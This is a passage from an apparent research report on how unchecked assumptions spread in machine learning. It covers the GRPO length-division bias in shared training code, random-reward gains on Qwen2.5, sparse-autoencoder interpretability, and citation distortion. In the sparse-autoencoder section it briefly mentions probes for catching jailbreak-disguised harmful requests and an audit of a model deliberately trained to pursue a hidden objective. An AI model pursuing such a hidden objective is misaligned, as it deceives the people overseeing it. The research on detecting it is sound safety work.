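A month earlier, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) had used the formula as an example of an error that the field had not properly corrected, in *Position*, a paper calling for conferences to publish refutations. They knew of no study that had checked whether using the correct divergence changes the results of the original experiments. They also describe the formula as a "loose" upper bound, which is true for short answers but too harsh for most long ones. Researchers who kept their sampled answers and the starting model could repeat the analysis without new human judgements.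 They would compute the starting model's probability for each chosen answer, recalculate the divergence and fit the curves again.

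## Shared training code and shared base models

The best-of-n formula spread through papers, where any reader could check it. Few readers check the code behind an experiment, and a paper usually gives the intended formula rather than the code that ran. In 2025, researchers compared the formulas with the code in several popular reinforcement learning libraries and found that they did not match.

### How a score changes a language model

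A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. One round of training with a policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of these tokens in four steps:

1. The model writes responses to a question, and the program records the probability of each token.
2. A reward model or a rule scores each finished response. In mathematics, the rule usually gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.
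3. The program computes an advantage, A, which measures how much better the response scored than expected.
4. The program adjusts the network. A positive advantage raises the probability of the response's tokens, and a negative one lowers it.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), published in 2017, became the usual method for RLHF. For each response, the program tries to increase

sum over tokens of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

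The ratio ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε so that one batch of responses cannot change the model too much. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a good response had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 does not improve the training objective.

PPO needs a second large network to estimate the expected score. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which avoids that cost. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and each response's advantage is

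A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct responses get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. GRPO then uses PPO's sum over tokens, but divides it by the number of tokens in the response.

### Dividing by length

Suppose one wrong response has 100 tokens and another has 1,000. Without division by length, every token in both would get a penalty of −0.58. With it, each token gets −0.0058 in the short response and −0.00058 in the long one, a tenth as much. Rewards shrink in the same way, so each token gets a larger reward in a short correct response than in a long one. Training therefore favours shorter responses among correct ones and longer responses among wrong ones.

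Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out this length bias in March 2025. They also found it in code for PPO, although PPO's objective, as they state it, contains no division by length. All five of the public code repositories they list had the same mismatch:

| Repository | Year | Purpose | Divides PPO's loss by response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 2020 | General library | Yes |
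| OpenRLHF | 2024 | General library | Yes |
| verl | 2024 | General library | Yes |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 2025 | Reproduction of DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Yes |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 2025 | Reproduction of DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Yes |

The mismatch is older than GRPO, so the libraries did not get it from DeepSeek's formula. Liu and colleagues guess that it came from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. Programmers pack that text into blocks of a fixed length, and averaging over a block keeps the numbers stable. This weights all tokens equally because the blocks are the same length, but responses vary in length, so the same averaging gives tokens in longer responses less weight.

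This history is plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not trace who copied code from whom. Several teams could have made the same choice independently, because averaging a list of penalties is natural. Written accounts of the methods also include the division. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) uses the same division by length in its objectives for pretraining and for later stages. *Lecture 4*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, includes a division in its formula for PPO. A student who checked a library against either source would therefore not see the division as an error.

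Liu and colleagues identified a second bias in GRPO, caused by dividing by the standard deviation. If one of eight responses is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division multiplies every advantage by about 3. If four are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages only double. The division therefore gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right.

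### Longer answers as a sign of reasoning

The length bias attracted attention because of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in January 2025. DeepSeek had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, one that had only been pretrained. During training, the model's responses grew much longer and its answers improved. It also wrote remarks such as "wait" and went back over its work, which became known as the "aha moment". Many researchers took the growing length as a sign that the model was learning to reason and check itself, and other teams reproduced the growth with their own code.

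Liu and colleagues argued that the length bias could account for some of the growth in response length. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, their version that omits both divisions. Responses grew longer at first under both methods. They kept growing after the rewards had begun to level off with GRPO, but not with Dr. GRPO. The model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers on test questions.

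The bias cannot explain all of the growth in response length in DeepSeek's model, because the bias alone should have shortened correct responses. On 500 mathematics questions, correct responses averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero. Wrong responses also grew about eightfold, from 1,039 characters to 8,206. Some of the increase probably reflects harder questions that only the trained model could solve and that take more working.

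The evidence on self-checking was also weaker than it had seemed. DeepSeek's base model already wrote "aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses from R1-Zero to each of a set of questions. For nearly half of the questions, responses with self-checking were no more accurate than those without it. The researchers note that self-checking might still help during training, by leading the model to try more approaches.

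### Removing the division

The correction is one line of code that replaces the response's length with a constant, such as the maximum length allowed. Hugging Face has since changed the default in TRL, whose reward trainer also helped to standardise the Bradley-Terry loss. According to its *GRPO Trainer* documentation, TRL now divides by the total number of tokens in a batch of responses, a method from a 2025 system called DAPO. In a batch with one response of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, every token's term is divided by 1,100, so all tokens count equally. Some bias remains because the total differs from batch to batch. TRL still offers the original GRPO loss, but the documentation advises against it.

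TRL still divides by the standard deviation by default, although its documentation cites Liu and colleagues' objection to doing so. Hugging Face cautions that without this division, the size of each update depends on the scale of the rewards.

It is less clear that the correction produces better models. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer questions by searching the web and found no clear gain from using Dr. GRPO instead of GRPO. A third method, RLOO, did better than GRPO, but they attribute this to RLOO using fresh responses for every update, because removing the two divisions alone had made little difference. RLOO does not divide by length either, yet the model's responses became longer with it than with GRPO.

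These results are compatible with Liu and colleagues' report that Dr. GRPO saved tokens while accuracy stayed about the same. The error therefore did more damage to the interpretation of experiments than to the models. For a team that only wanted a higher test score, the only drawback was longer responses, but the error could mislead a researcher who used response length as evidence of reasoning.

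### An error in an optional setting

Another error in TRL became known in 2026. It affected importance sampling, which uses the ratio ρ to correct for responses having been written by a slightly older version of the model. Normally each token has its own ratio. TRL also offers a sequence-level setting, which averages the logarithms of the token ratios to produce a single ratio for the whole response. If a response has two tokens with ratios of 2 and 0.5, the logarithms cancel and the single ratio is 1.

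TRL can apply the same kind of correction to the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. Contributors to VeRL (2025), one of the five repositories in the table, had argued that the usual estimate of this penalty was biased, and DeepSeek later published a correction that multiplies each token's penalty by that token's own ratio. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a mistake in one line of TRL, which used the response's single ratio for every token instead. In the two-token example, TRL would have left both penalties unchanged when it should have doubled one and halved the other.

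Bajaj reports that the loss fell normally, rewards rose and benchmark scores looked plausible. A contributor found the mistake only by comparing the code with DeepSeek's specification. But Bajaj's account of the case includes no measurements from an affected run, and the number of such runs is unknown. Bajaj's formula also uses the starting model where the library's Hugging Face documentation uses the version of the model that generated the responses.

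The error probably affected few people. It occurred only when the sequence-level setting, a KL penalty and the optional correction to that penalty were all on, and all three are off by default in TRL. GSPO, the best-known method with sequence-level ratios, uses no KL penalty, and its recipe in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets the penalty to zero.

Even a rarely used line of code can spread to other libraries, because programmers treat a popular library as the standard. Liger, a library of faster training code that TRL users can switch on, used per-token ratios for this correction, while TRL used the single ratio. Contributors to Liger noticed the difference, assumed that TRL was right and proposed changing Liger to match. Liger's tests had not caught the difference because their reference code also used per-token ratios, so the contributors proposed changing that code too. If Bajaj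 is right about which version is correct, the proposal would have replaced correct code with the error and altered the test that could have detected it.

Other mistakes are easy to see. Liger-Kernel (2026) at one point lacked an importance-sampling correction that TRL applied to responses from a separate, faster text generator. Its gradients, which determine the size of each update, were about 100 times larger than TRL's, and a contributor added the missing correction.

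### One family of base models

Liu and colleagues observe that most projects reproducing DeepSeek-R1-Zero also started from the same family of models, Qwen2.5, which the Chinese company Alibaba released for download. This choice was sensible because reinforcement learning can only reinforce correct answers that a model sometimes produces, and Qwen2.5 models found a correct answer within eight attempts more often than any other model Liu and colleagues tested.

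The Qwen2.5 models were unusual in another way. A base model has learned to continue text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Researchers therefore wrap the question in a template, such as a line stating that a user asks and an assistant answers. Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often with a suitable template, but Qwen2.5 models answered every question without one. The specialised mathematics versions also scored best that way, averaged over five mathematics tests:

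| How researchers posed the question | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| After four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| In DeepSeek-R1's template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| In Qwen's own template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| With no template | 33.1% | 38.2% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on text that included questions joined to their answers, which would mean they were not base models in the usual sense. They could not inspect the data, but they tested the idea on a small Llama model. Reinforcement learning raised its average score only from 3.3% to 6.8%. After they trained another copy on mathematical text and then on joined questions and answers, reinforcement learning raised its average score from 0.1% to 20.7%.

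The choice of template therefore affects how much improvement is attributed to reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues' own trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 51.4%, which is 24.9 points higher than the untrained model with Qwen's template, but only 13.2 points higher than the same model with no template. Nearly half of the apparent gain was ability that the untrained model already showed when the template was removed.

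### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed how far this could mislead researchers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, but replaced the rewards for correct answers with rewards that carried little or no useful information. They then measured the change in accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. Shao and colleagues reported these gains:

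| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance alone | 21.4 points |
| The required format, whatever the answer | 13.8 points |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. The same rewards often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen could see a gain of 20 points and credit the reward, even if random rewards would have produced the same gain. Shao and colleagues advised researchers to test their methods on several kinds of model.

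Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping. Without it, random rewards should have no effect on average, because they push each token up as often as down. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.05 reaches its upper limit at 0.06. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach its limit at 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never stops its rise but does limit its fall. On balance, clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do.

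Qwen2.5-Math models tended to write computer code as part of their reasoning, without running it. Under spurious rewards, the share of responses containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%. Accuracy rose along with it, according to *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter by one of the paper's co-authors. On this account, the training taught the models little mathematics and mainly made them use a helpful habit more often.

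Some of the gain was possible without training. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reported that an irrelevant prompt improved the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with Qwen's default prompt. In Liu and colleagues' tests, removing Qwen's template raised the untrained model's score on that benchmark from 50.6% to 69.0%.

### Rival explanations

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards work. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that they lead Qwen2.5-Math to retrieve answers it memorised during pretraining. If so, the gains should shrink on problems written after the model was built, whereas a habit of reasoning in code should help with new problems too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, or how widely it spreads its choices, and that a model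 that favours its most likely tokens more strongly may answer better without having learned anything from the rewards.

Another proposal is that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong responses for a random reward to reinforce. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested this with two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later in its development. Both trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. The results still differed, so the quality of the responses cannot be the whole explanation. The difference also shows that the name of a model family is only a rough guide to how a model will react to random rewards.

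Random rewards do not always help Qwen either. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for a fraction of the questions. When they reversed half, which leaves no useful information on average, Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing. They used PPO and a general-purpose model, while Shao and colleagues used GRPO and a mathematics model, and either difference could matter.

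With rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, the same Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Someone who tested only Qwen would have concluded that reward errors hardly matter.

Qwen2.5 has remained a common starting point. Hugging Face uses a Qwen2.5 model in its introductory example for GRPO, so newcomers who copy the example adopt both the library's loss and the model. Wan and colleagues ran all their 2026 experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and list this as a limitation. It also limits their finding that removing GRPO's two divisions made no clear difference.

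## Sparse linear features in interpretability

Response length proved a poor guide to whether a model had learned to reason. Interpretability researchers look for better evidence in the numbers a network computes while processing text. In much of their work since 2023, they have assumed that a network represents each concept as a direction in these numbers, with only a few concepts active at once. Alignment researchers did much to spread this assumption, partly because they hoped to detect deception in models that appear to behave well.

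### Concepts as directions

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers called activations. A list of 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of proportions among the numbers. If each concept, or feature, has its own direction, the activations x are roughly a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

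Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. The assumption is linear because the features add up, and sparse because nearly all the f values are zero for any one token. A Korean article about baseball might activate features for Korean and for baseball, but not those for DNA or legal citations.

Single neurons rarely match single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This works only if few features are active at the same time, because overlapping features interfere with each other.

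The linear part of the assumption is older than this work. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that simple arithmetic on the lists of numbers that represent words could capture relations between their meanings. In May 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so not every concept is represented by a single direction.

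### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to find the feature directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this procedure:

1. Run a language model on a large amount of text and record its activations x at one layer.
2. For each candidate feature, measure how far x extends along the feature's direction, add a learned offset, and replace any negative result with zero. This gives a coefficient c.
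3. Multiply each direction by its coefficient and add up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂.
4. Adjust the directions and offsets to reduce the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_m|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises large coefficients and pushes most coefficients to zero. α sets the balance between the two terms. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate each feature and writes a label for it.

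Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, the offsets are zero, and α is 0.1. If only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 2, its coefficient is 2. The other two get −1, which becomes 0. The reconstruction is exact and the loss is 0.2. If features 1 and 2 are each present with a strength of 1, each gets a coefficient of 0.5, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be and the loss is 0.35.

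The penalty also distorts the first case slightly, because shrinking the coefficient from 2 to 1.95 would lower the loss. Later designs such as TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients, avoid this shrinkage. But all these designs reward accurate and sparse reconstruction, which does not guarantee that the language model uses the directions they find.

### From two papers to a shared toolkit

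In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues published features that were easier to explain than neurons or the directions found by standard statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last one. In October, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic extracted 4,096 features from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. One author rated features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 was fairly interpretable.

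Bricken and colleagues took "an agnostic position" on whether networks really consist of features or features are just a convenient description. They said they had found no satisfactory measure of whether an autoencoder was working, and they warned that a one-layer model might be unusually linear.

The method spread quickly anyway. Researchers had shared training code by the end of 2023, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing labelled features, opened in March 2024. Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet in May and OpenAI applied them to GPT-4 in June. In August, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a suite of trained SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, so researchers no longer had to train their own. A similar suite for Llama 3.1 followed.

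In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and studying their basic science. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 paper by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at the same company, begins by calling SAEs "an effective technique" for finding interpretable features. By December 2024, researchers had published eight SAE designs and judged them mostly by proxy measures such as reconstruction error.

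### Features in random networks

As a control, Bricken and colleagues (2023) shuffled the weights of their model, trained an SAE on the result, and found features for single tokens along with others they could not interpret. In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues reported a similar comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on open models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE and used it to judge which tokens would activate the feature.

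For the largest model, the explanations scored about as well on the random network as on the trained one. For the smallest, they scored lower on the random versions, which fits the earlier control. The score fell to near chance when the researchers replaced each token's input with fresh random noise, so it could at least detect a complete lack of structure.

A random network has learned no concepts, so a high score does not show that an SAE has found any. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network may preserve or even strengthen. They also found that features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained networks but stayed tied to one or a few in random networks, a difference the score did not capture. The result therefore casts doubt on the score that researchers had used to judge SAEs, but it does not show whether the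 features of trained networks are real.

### Steering and probing against simple baselines

Also in January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods at detecting whether a text contained a concept and at steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it brings the concept into its answers. The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope features, 500 for each of four layers. The simpler methods learned each concept from 144 examples written by a language model, which together cost less than a cent.

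One simple baseline, difference in means, takes a model's average activations on texts with a concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
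| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

SAEs detected concepts much better when Wu and colleagues used the examples, rather than the labels, to choose the feature, so poor labels caused much of the failure. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tended to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But even when the examples were used to choose the feature, a program that only counted words detected concepts about as well as the SAEs, and choosing features this way did not improve steering.

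*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., February 2025) tested whether SAE probes would help a researcher who already had standard probes. Probes are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. Across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, adding SAE probes slightly lowered average accuracy when there was plenty of balanced data. SAE probes also gave no overall benefit when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and they often did worse than standard probes when the test data differed from the training data. For example, one SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (0.99 on the detection scale above) but scored only 0.64 on French translations.

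The choice of baseline made a large difference. SAE probes that read only the last token of a text beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. When only the SAE probes could use every token, they won on 19.6%, but this fell to 8.7% once the baselines could too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post about the study, the team wrote that they "were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", which disappeared when they found stronger baselines.

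Difference in means and linear probes also treat a concept as a direction, so their success supports the linear part of the assumption. These results count against the training method, because optimising for sparse reconstruction did not reliably find the directions people needed.

### Google DeepMind changes priorities

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test closer to safety work. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. They used 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 from other sources for testing, some with jailbreaks the probes had never seen. They expected SAEs to do well here, because a probe that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

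An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary probe also scored about 0.05 lower on the new prompts when it was given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the SAE had discarded useful information.

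By April 2025 the team had published these results and said it was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Seven of the eight authors had also written the 2024 paper that called SAEs effective. Smith and colleagues said their own experiment would not have been enough on its own to make them change course. They were also responding to other groups' negative results and to the small number of successes, which mostly involved niche or contrived tasks.

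The experiment did show one use for SAEs. A feature for question marks revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and the team removed this accidental clue. The linear probe probably benefited from the cleaner data, so the comparison somewhat understates what SAEs contributed. Smith and colleagues also could not tell whether the SAEs had missed the model's concept of harmful intent or the model had no single such concept. In the second case, an SAE could work as intended and still be little help with this task.

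### Data that fit the assumption exactly

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by creating artificial data with known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each data point. They then gave four SAE designs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

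When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another popular design recovered only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7–9%. They found almost only the most common features. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which researchers would normally take as a sign of success. The training method can therefore fail even when the geometric assumption is true.

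TopK also depends on how many features it can use at a time, and nobody knows how to choose that number for a real network. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites another artificial experiment in which TopK recovered 98.4% of features when it could use 20 at a time but only 23.4% when it could use 50.

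Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models with some parts fixed at random values, or with the directions kept within about 37 degrees of random starting points. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted edits, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal SAEs. The standard scores therefore barely distinguish the two. This doesn't show that normal SAE features are random, because the restricted versions could still learn a good deal.

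### Replies, audits and current use

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that AxBench had underrated SAEs. They labelled SAE features by matching them to Stack Exchange tags, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features performed nearly as well as LoRA, though prompting still did better. They also argued that prompting can seem an unfair comparison, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but it is weaker evidence about typical features because they selected the best matches.

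The case for SAEs is stronger when researchers do not know in advance what they are looking for. A linear probe for deception requires examples of deception, whereas an SAE can reveal something nobody thought to test for. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. Their success is encouraging for model audits, but the exercise did not establish how much the SAEs added to the other methods.

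In an October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary probe when the target is known, and trying simple directions before SAEs when the goal is to control a model's output. In one benchmark on controlling which language a model writes in, difference in means scored 84.5 on the original activations and 42.3 on SAE features. They consider SAEs more worthwhile when researchers can reuse one set of features to explore many questions.

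They also warn that a successful edit does not prove that a feature explains the model's normal behaviour. They cite Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, who showed that an edit can change an answer through a route the network does not otherwise use. An auditor who relied on such an edit could misidentify the cause of a dangerous behaviour.

Some researchers still present the original hope as an established result. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), also from October, describes SAE features as "highly monosemantic", meaning that each represents a single concept. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), however, notes that the efficacy of SAEs "remains debated".

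### Sixteen months from adoption to test

The tests of January 2025 came about 16 months after Cunningham and colleagues' paper. Other researchers had published narrower negative results after about a year, on separating geographical facts and removing knowledge of bioweapons. AxBench appeared only five months after Gemma Scope. The linear part of the assumption took longer to be challenged, as researchers discovered circular features 11 years after the work on word arithmetic.

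Public models and shared tools probably account for much of this speed. Pythia's developers had released its weights from both before and after training, which gave Heap and colleagues one of their random networks. Wu, Kantamneni and Smith and their colleagues all used Gemma Scope, so Google DeepMind had given outside researchers the tools to criticise a method it was promoting. The tests also required little computation. Difference in means needs almost none, and Korznikov and colleagues could train each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor using public code.

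Google DeepMind's willingness to report a failure also mattered, because without it outsiders could not have learned why a leading team had changed its priorities. Smith and colleagues did not think the findings were a good fit for a paper, so they released them as an informal post.

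## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the eight cases. "First use" means the first use in machine learning for the purpose discussed earlier in this report, and the lag is the time from then to the first direct test within the field.

| Assumption | First use | Earlier objections | Main channel of spread | First direct test | Lag | Result | Default changed? |
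|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.i.d. data | 1971 | None found before adoption; Hand, 2006 | Textbooks and ready-split benchmarks | 2011 | 40 years | Scores often fail to carry over, but rankings mostly do | No, but researchers added tests on shifted data |
| Boltzmann rationality | 2007 | Debreu, 1960; Tversky and Kahneman, 1970s | Papers, then a shared formalism | 2022 | 15 years | Misses people's habits | No |
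| Bradley-Terry reward models | 2017 | Condorcet, 1785; Tversky, 1969 | Papers and a public library | 2022, on whether annotators agree | 5 years | Annotators mostly share tastes; later work found cycles and misranked answers | No |
| Summed reward | 2017 | Ho and colleagues, 2015 | Copied along with the Bradley-Terry loss | 2022 | 5 years | Regret describes people better | No, but it matters little for single answers |
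| Fixed values | 2000 | Strotz, 1955; von Weizsäcker, 1971 | The definition of an MDP | 2024 | 24 years | A system can gain by changing its users | No |
| Best-of-n formula | 2020 | None found | Citation | 2024 | Over 3 years | An upper bound, nearly exact for long answers | Correction published; no known reanalysis by mid-2025 |
| Division by response length | 2020 | None found | Shared libraries | 2025 | 5 years | Longer wrong answers, similar accuracy | Yes, in TRL |
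| Sparse linear features | 2023 | The authors' own caveats | Released tools and open models | 2025 | 16 months | Simple baselines often did as well or better | Partly |

Some of these dates are matters of judgement. The first lag would be 48 years if only the rebuilt ImageNet of 2019 counted as a proper test of the i.i.d. assumption, and the second would be shorter if psychologists' own experiments on Luce's choice rule were counted.

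The lags look shorter for recent assumptions, partly because an assumption from 2023 cannot have a lag of more than three years by 2026. The table therefore does not show that researchers have become quicker to test assumptions. The difficulty of a test does not explain the lag either. Anyone could have refuted the best-of-n formula with pencil and paper, yet it lasted more than twice as long as the untested case for sparse autoencoders, which required trained networks to test.

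In four cases, critics had published objections to the assumption before machine learning researchers adopted it. All four are assumptions about people that economists and psychologists had studied for decades.

### How caveats disappear

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed one medical belief through 242 papers. The belief is that β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. Of the ten papers that had data on the question, four supported the belief, all from one laboratory, and six weakened or refuted it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the citations to these ten, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers averaged about two.

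Later papers also dropped caveats. Early papers had suggested that the protein might appear before other damage, and later ones cited this as established fact. Of the 37 citations on this point, nine were to papers that did not discuss the timing. Much of the spread happened through review articles. When Greenberg traced every chain of citations, 95% of the chains ran through four reviews by a single research group.

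Greenberg chose one belief and did not test whether it was true, so his study shows how unfounded authority can arise but not how often it does. Citation bias can be much milder than in the case he studied. According to *Selective citation in scientific literature*, studies reporting harm from bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, were only 1.5 times as likely to be cited as studies that did not.

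Citation can also add hedges to a claim. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, traced the claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for these figures contained original data. A hedged claim was restated as fact along 9% of citation chains, as when "up to 40%" became 40%, while an unhedged claim gained a hedge along about 8%. The 70% figure also lies within the 45% to 90% range that the data allow, so a claim can spread through careless citation and still be roughly right.

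In machine learning, later papers left out the best-of-n formula's condition about "point masses" and the Bradley-Terry loss's allowance for random answers. In both cases, at least one person who wrote the original caveat also co-wrote the paper that omitted it, so careless copying by strangers cannot explain either omission. The authors may have thought the caveat unimportant for their purpose, and the best-of-n condition is mostly unimportant for long answers.

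An assumption can also become entrenched without losing its caveats. Textbooks and software guides still warn that real data are seldom i.i.d., but the random split remains the default.

### Settings that nobody reads as claims

An assumption is harder to question when it is written in code than when it is stated in a paper. A line of code that divides by response length contains no explicit claim for which a reader could ask for evidence, and it runs without error whether or not it suits the task.

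The interviews by Mothilal and colleagues suggest how such choices escape notice. Practitioners seldom examined assumptions they saw as a project's foundation, but found it easier to examine those tied to a particular decision about data or a model. They recorded assumptions informally, often in change logs, and rarely updated the record after acting on one. Several said that people forget an assumption unless someone spells it out as soon as it is noticed. One data scientist treated the safety reports accompanying language models as just "terms and conditions".

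The researchers chose their 22 interviewees, few of them academics, from 52 volunteers, most of whom probably had some interest in the subject. Interviews also cannot uncover assumptions that people do not know they are making, so the researchers asked participants to analyse extracts from the documentation of three language models.

Shared code also gives every team the same answer, whatever its circumstances. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates a similar situation, in which 100 researchers each make 20 yes-or-no decisions about their methods. An AI tool can advise on ten of these decisions, and it recommends whatever the most successful researcher is doing, regardless of the user's other ten decisions.

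This advice reliably helped only when the two sets of decisions were largely independent and people used the tool in moderation. When the decisions were more interdependent, the advice had negligible benefits at best, and heavy use did harm. On average it reduced the variety of methods by 25%. In communities whose members could explore many decisions themselves, early gains often turned into losses because everyone settled too soon on the same solution.

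Dividing by length may be an example of advice that ignores its context, if programmers did carry it over from pretraining. But the simulated researchers always know at once whether a change improves their results, and they reject it if it does not. The simulation therefore shows how uniform methods can do harm even when nobody is wrong, but not how a false assumption survives.

### Simulated annotators

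Researchers often test methods that learn from comparisons on simulated people, because real judgements are slow to collect and a simulation has a known reward function to check the results against. If the simulated people follow the same assumption as the method, the test cannot show that real people violate it.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to make these tests more realistic with B-Pref, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. Earlier evaluations had used a perfect annotator who always preferred the clip with the higher total reward. B-Pref adds five imperfect annotators, each with one flaw.

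Someone who judges two cars near a wall by regret would almost always prefer the one that has escaped with a scrape to the one that is about to crash.

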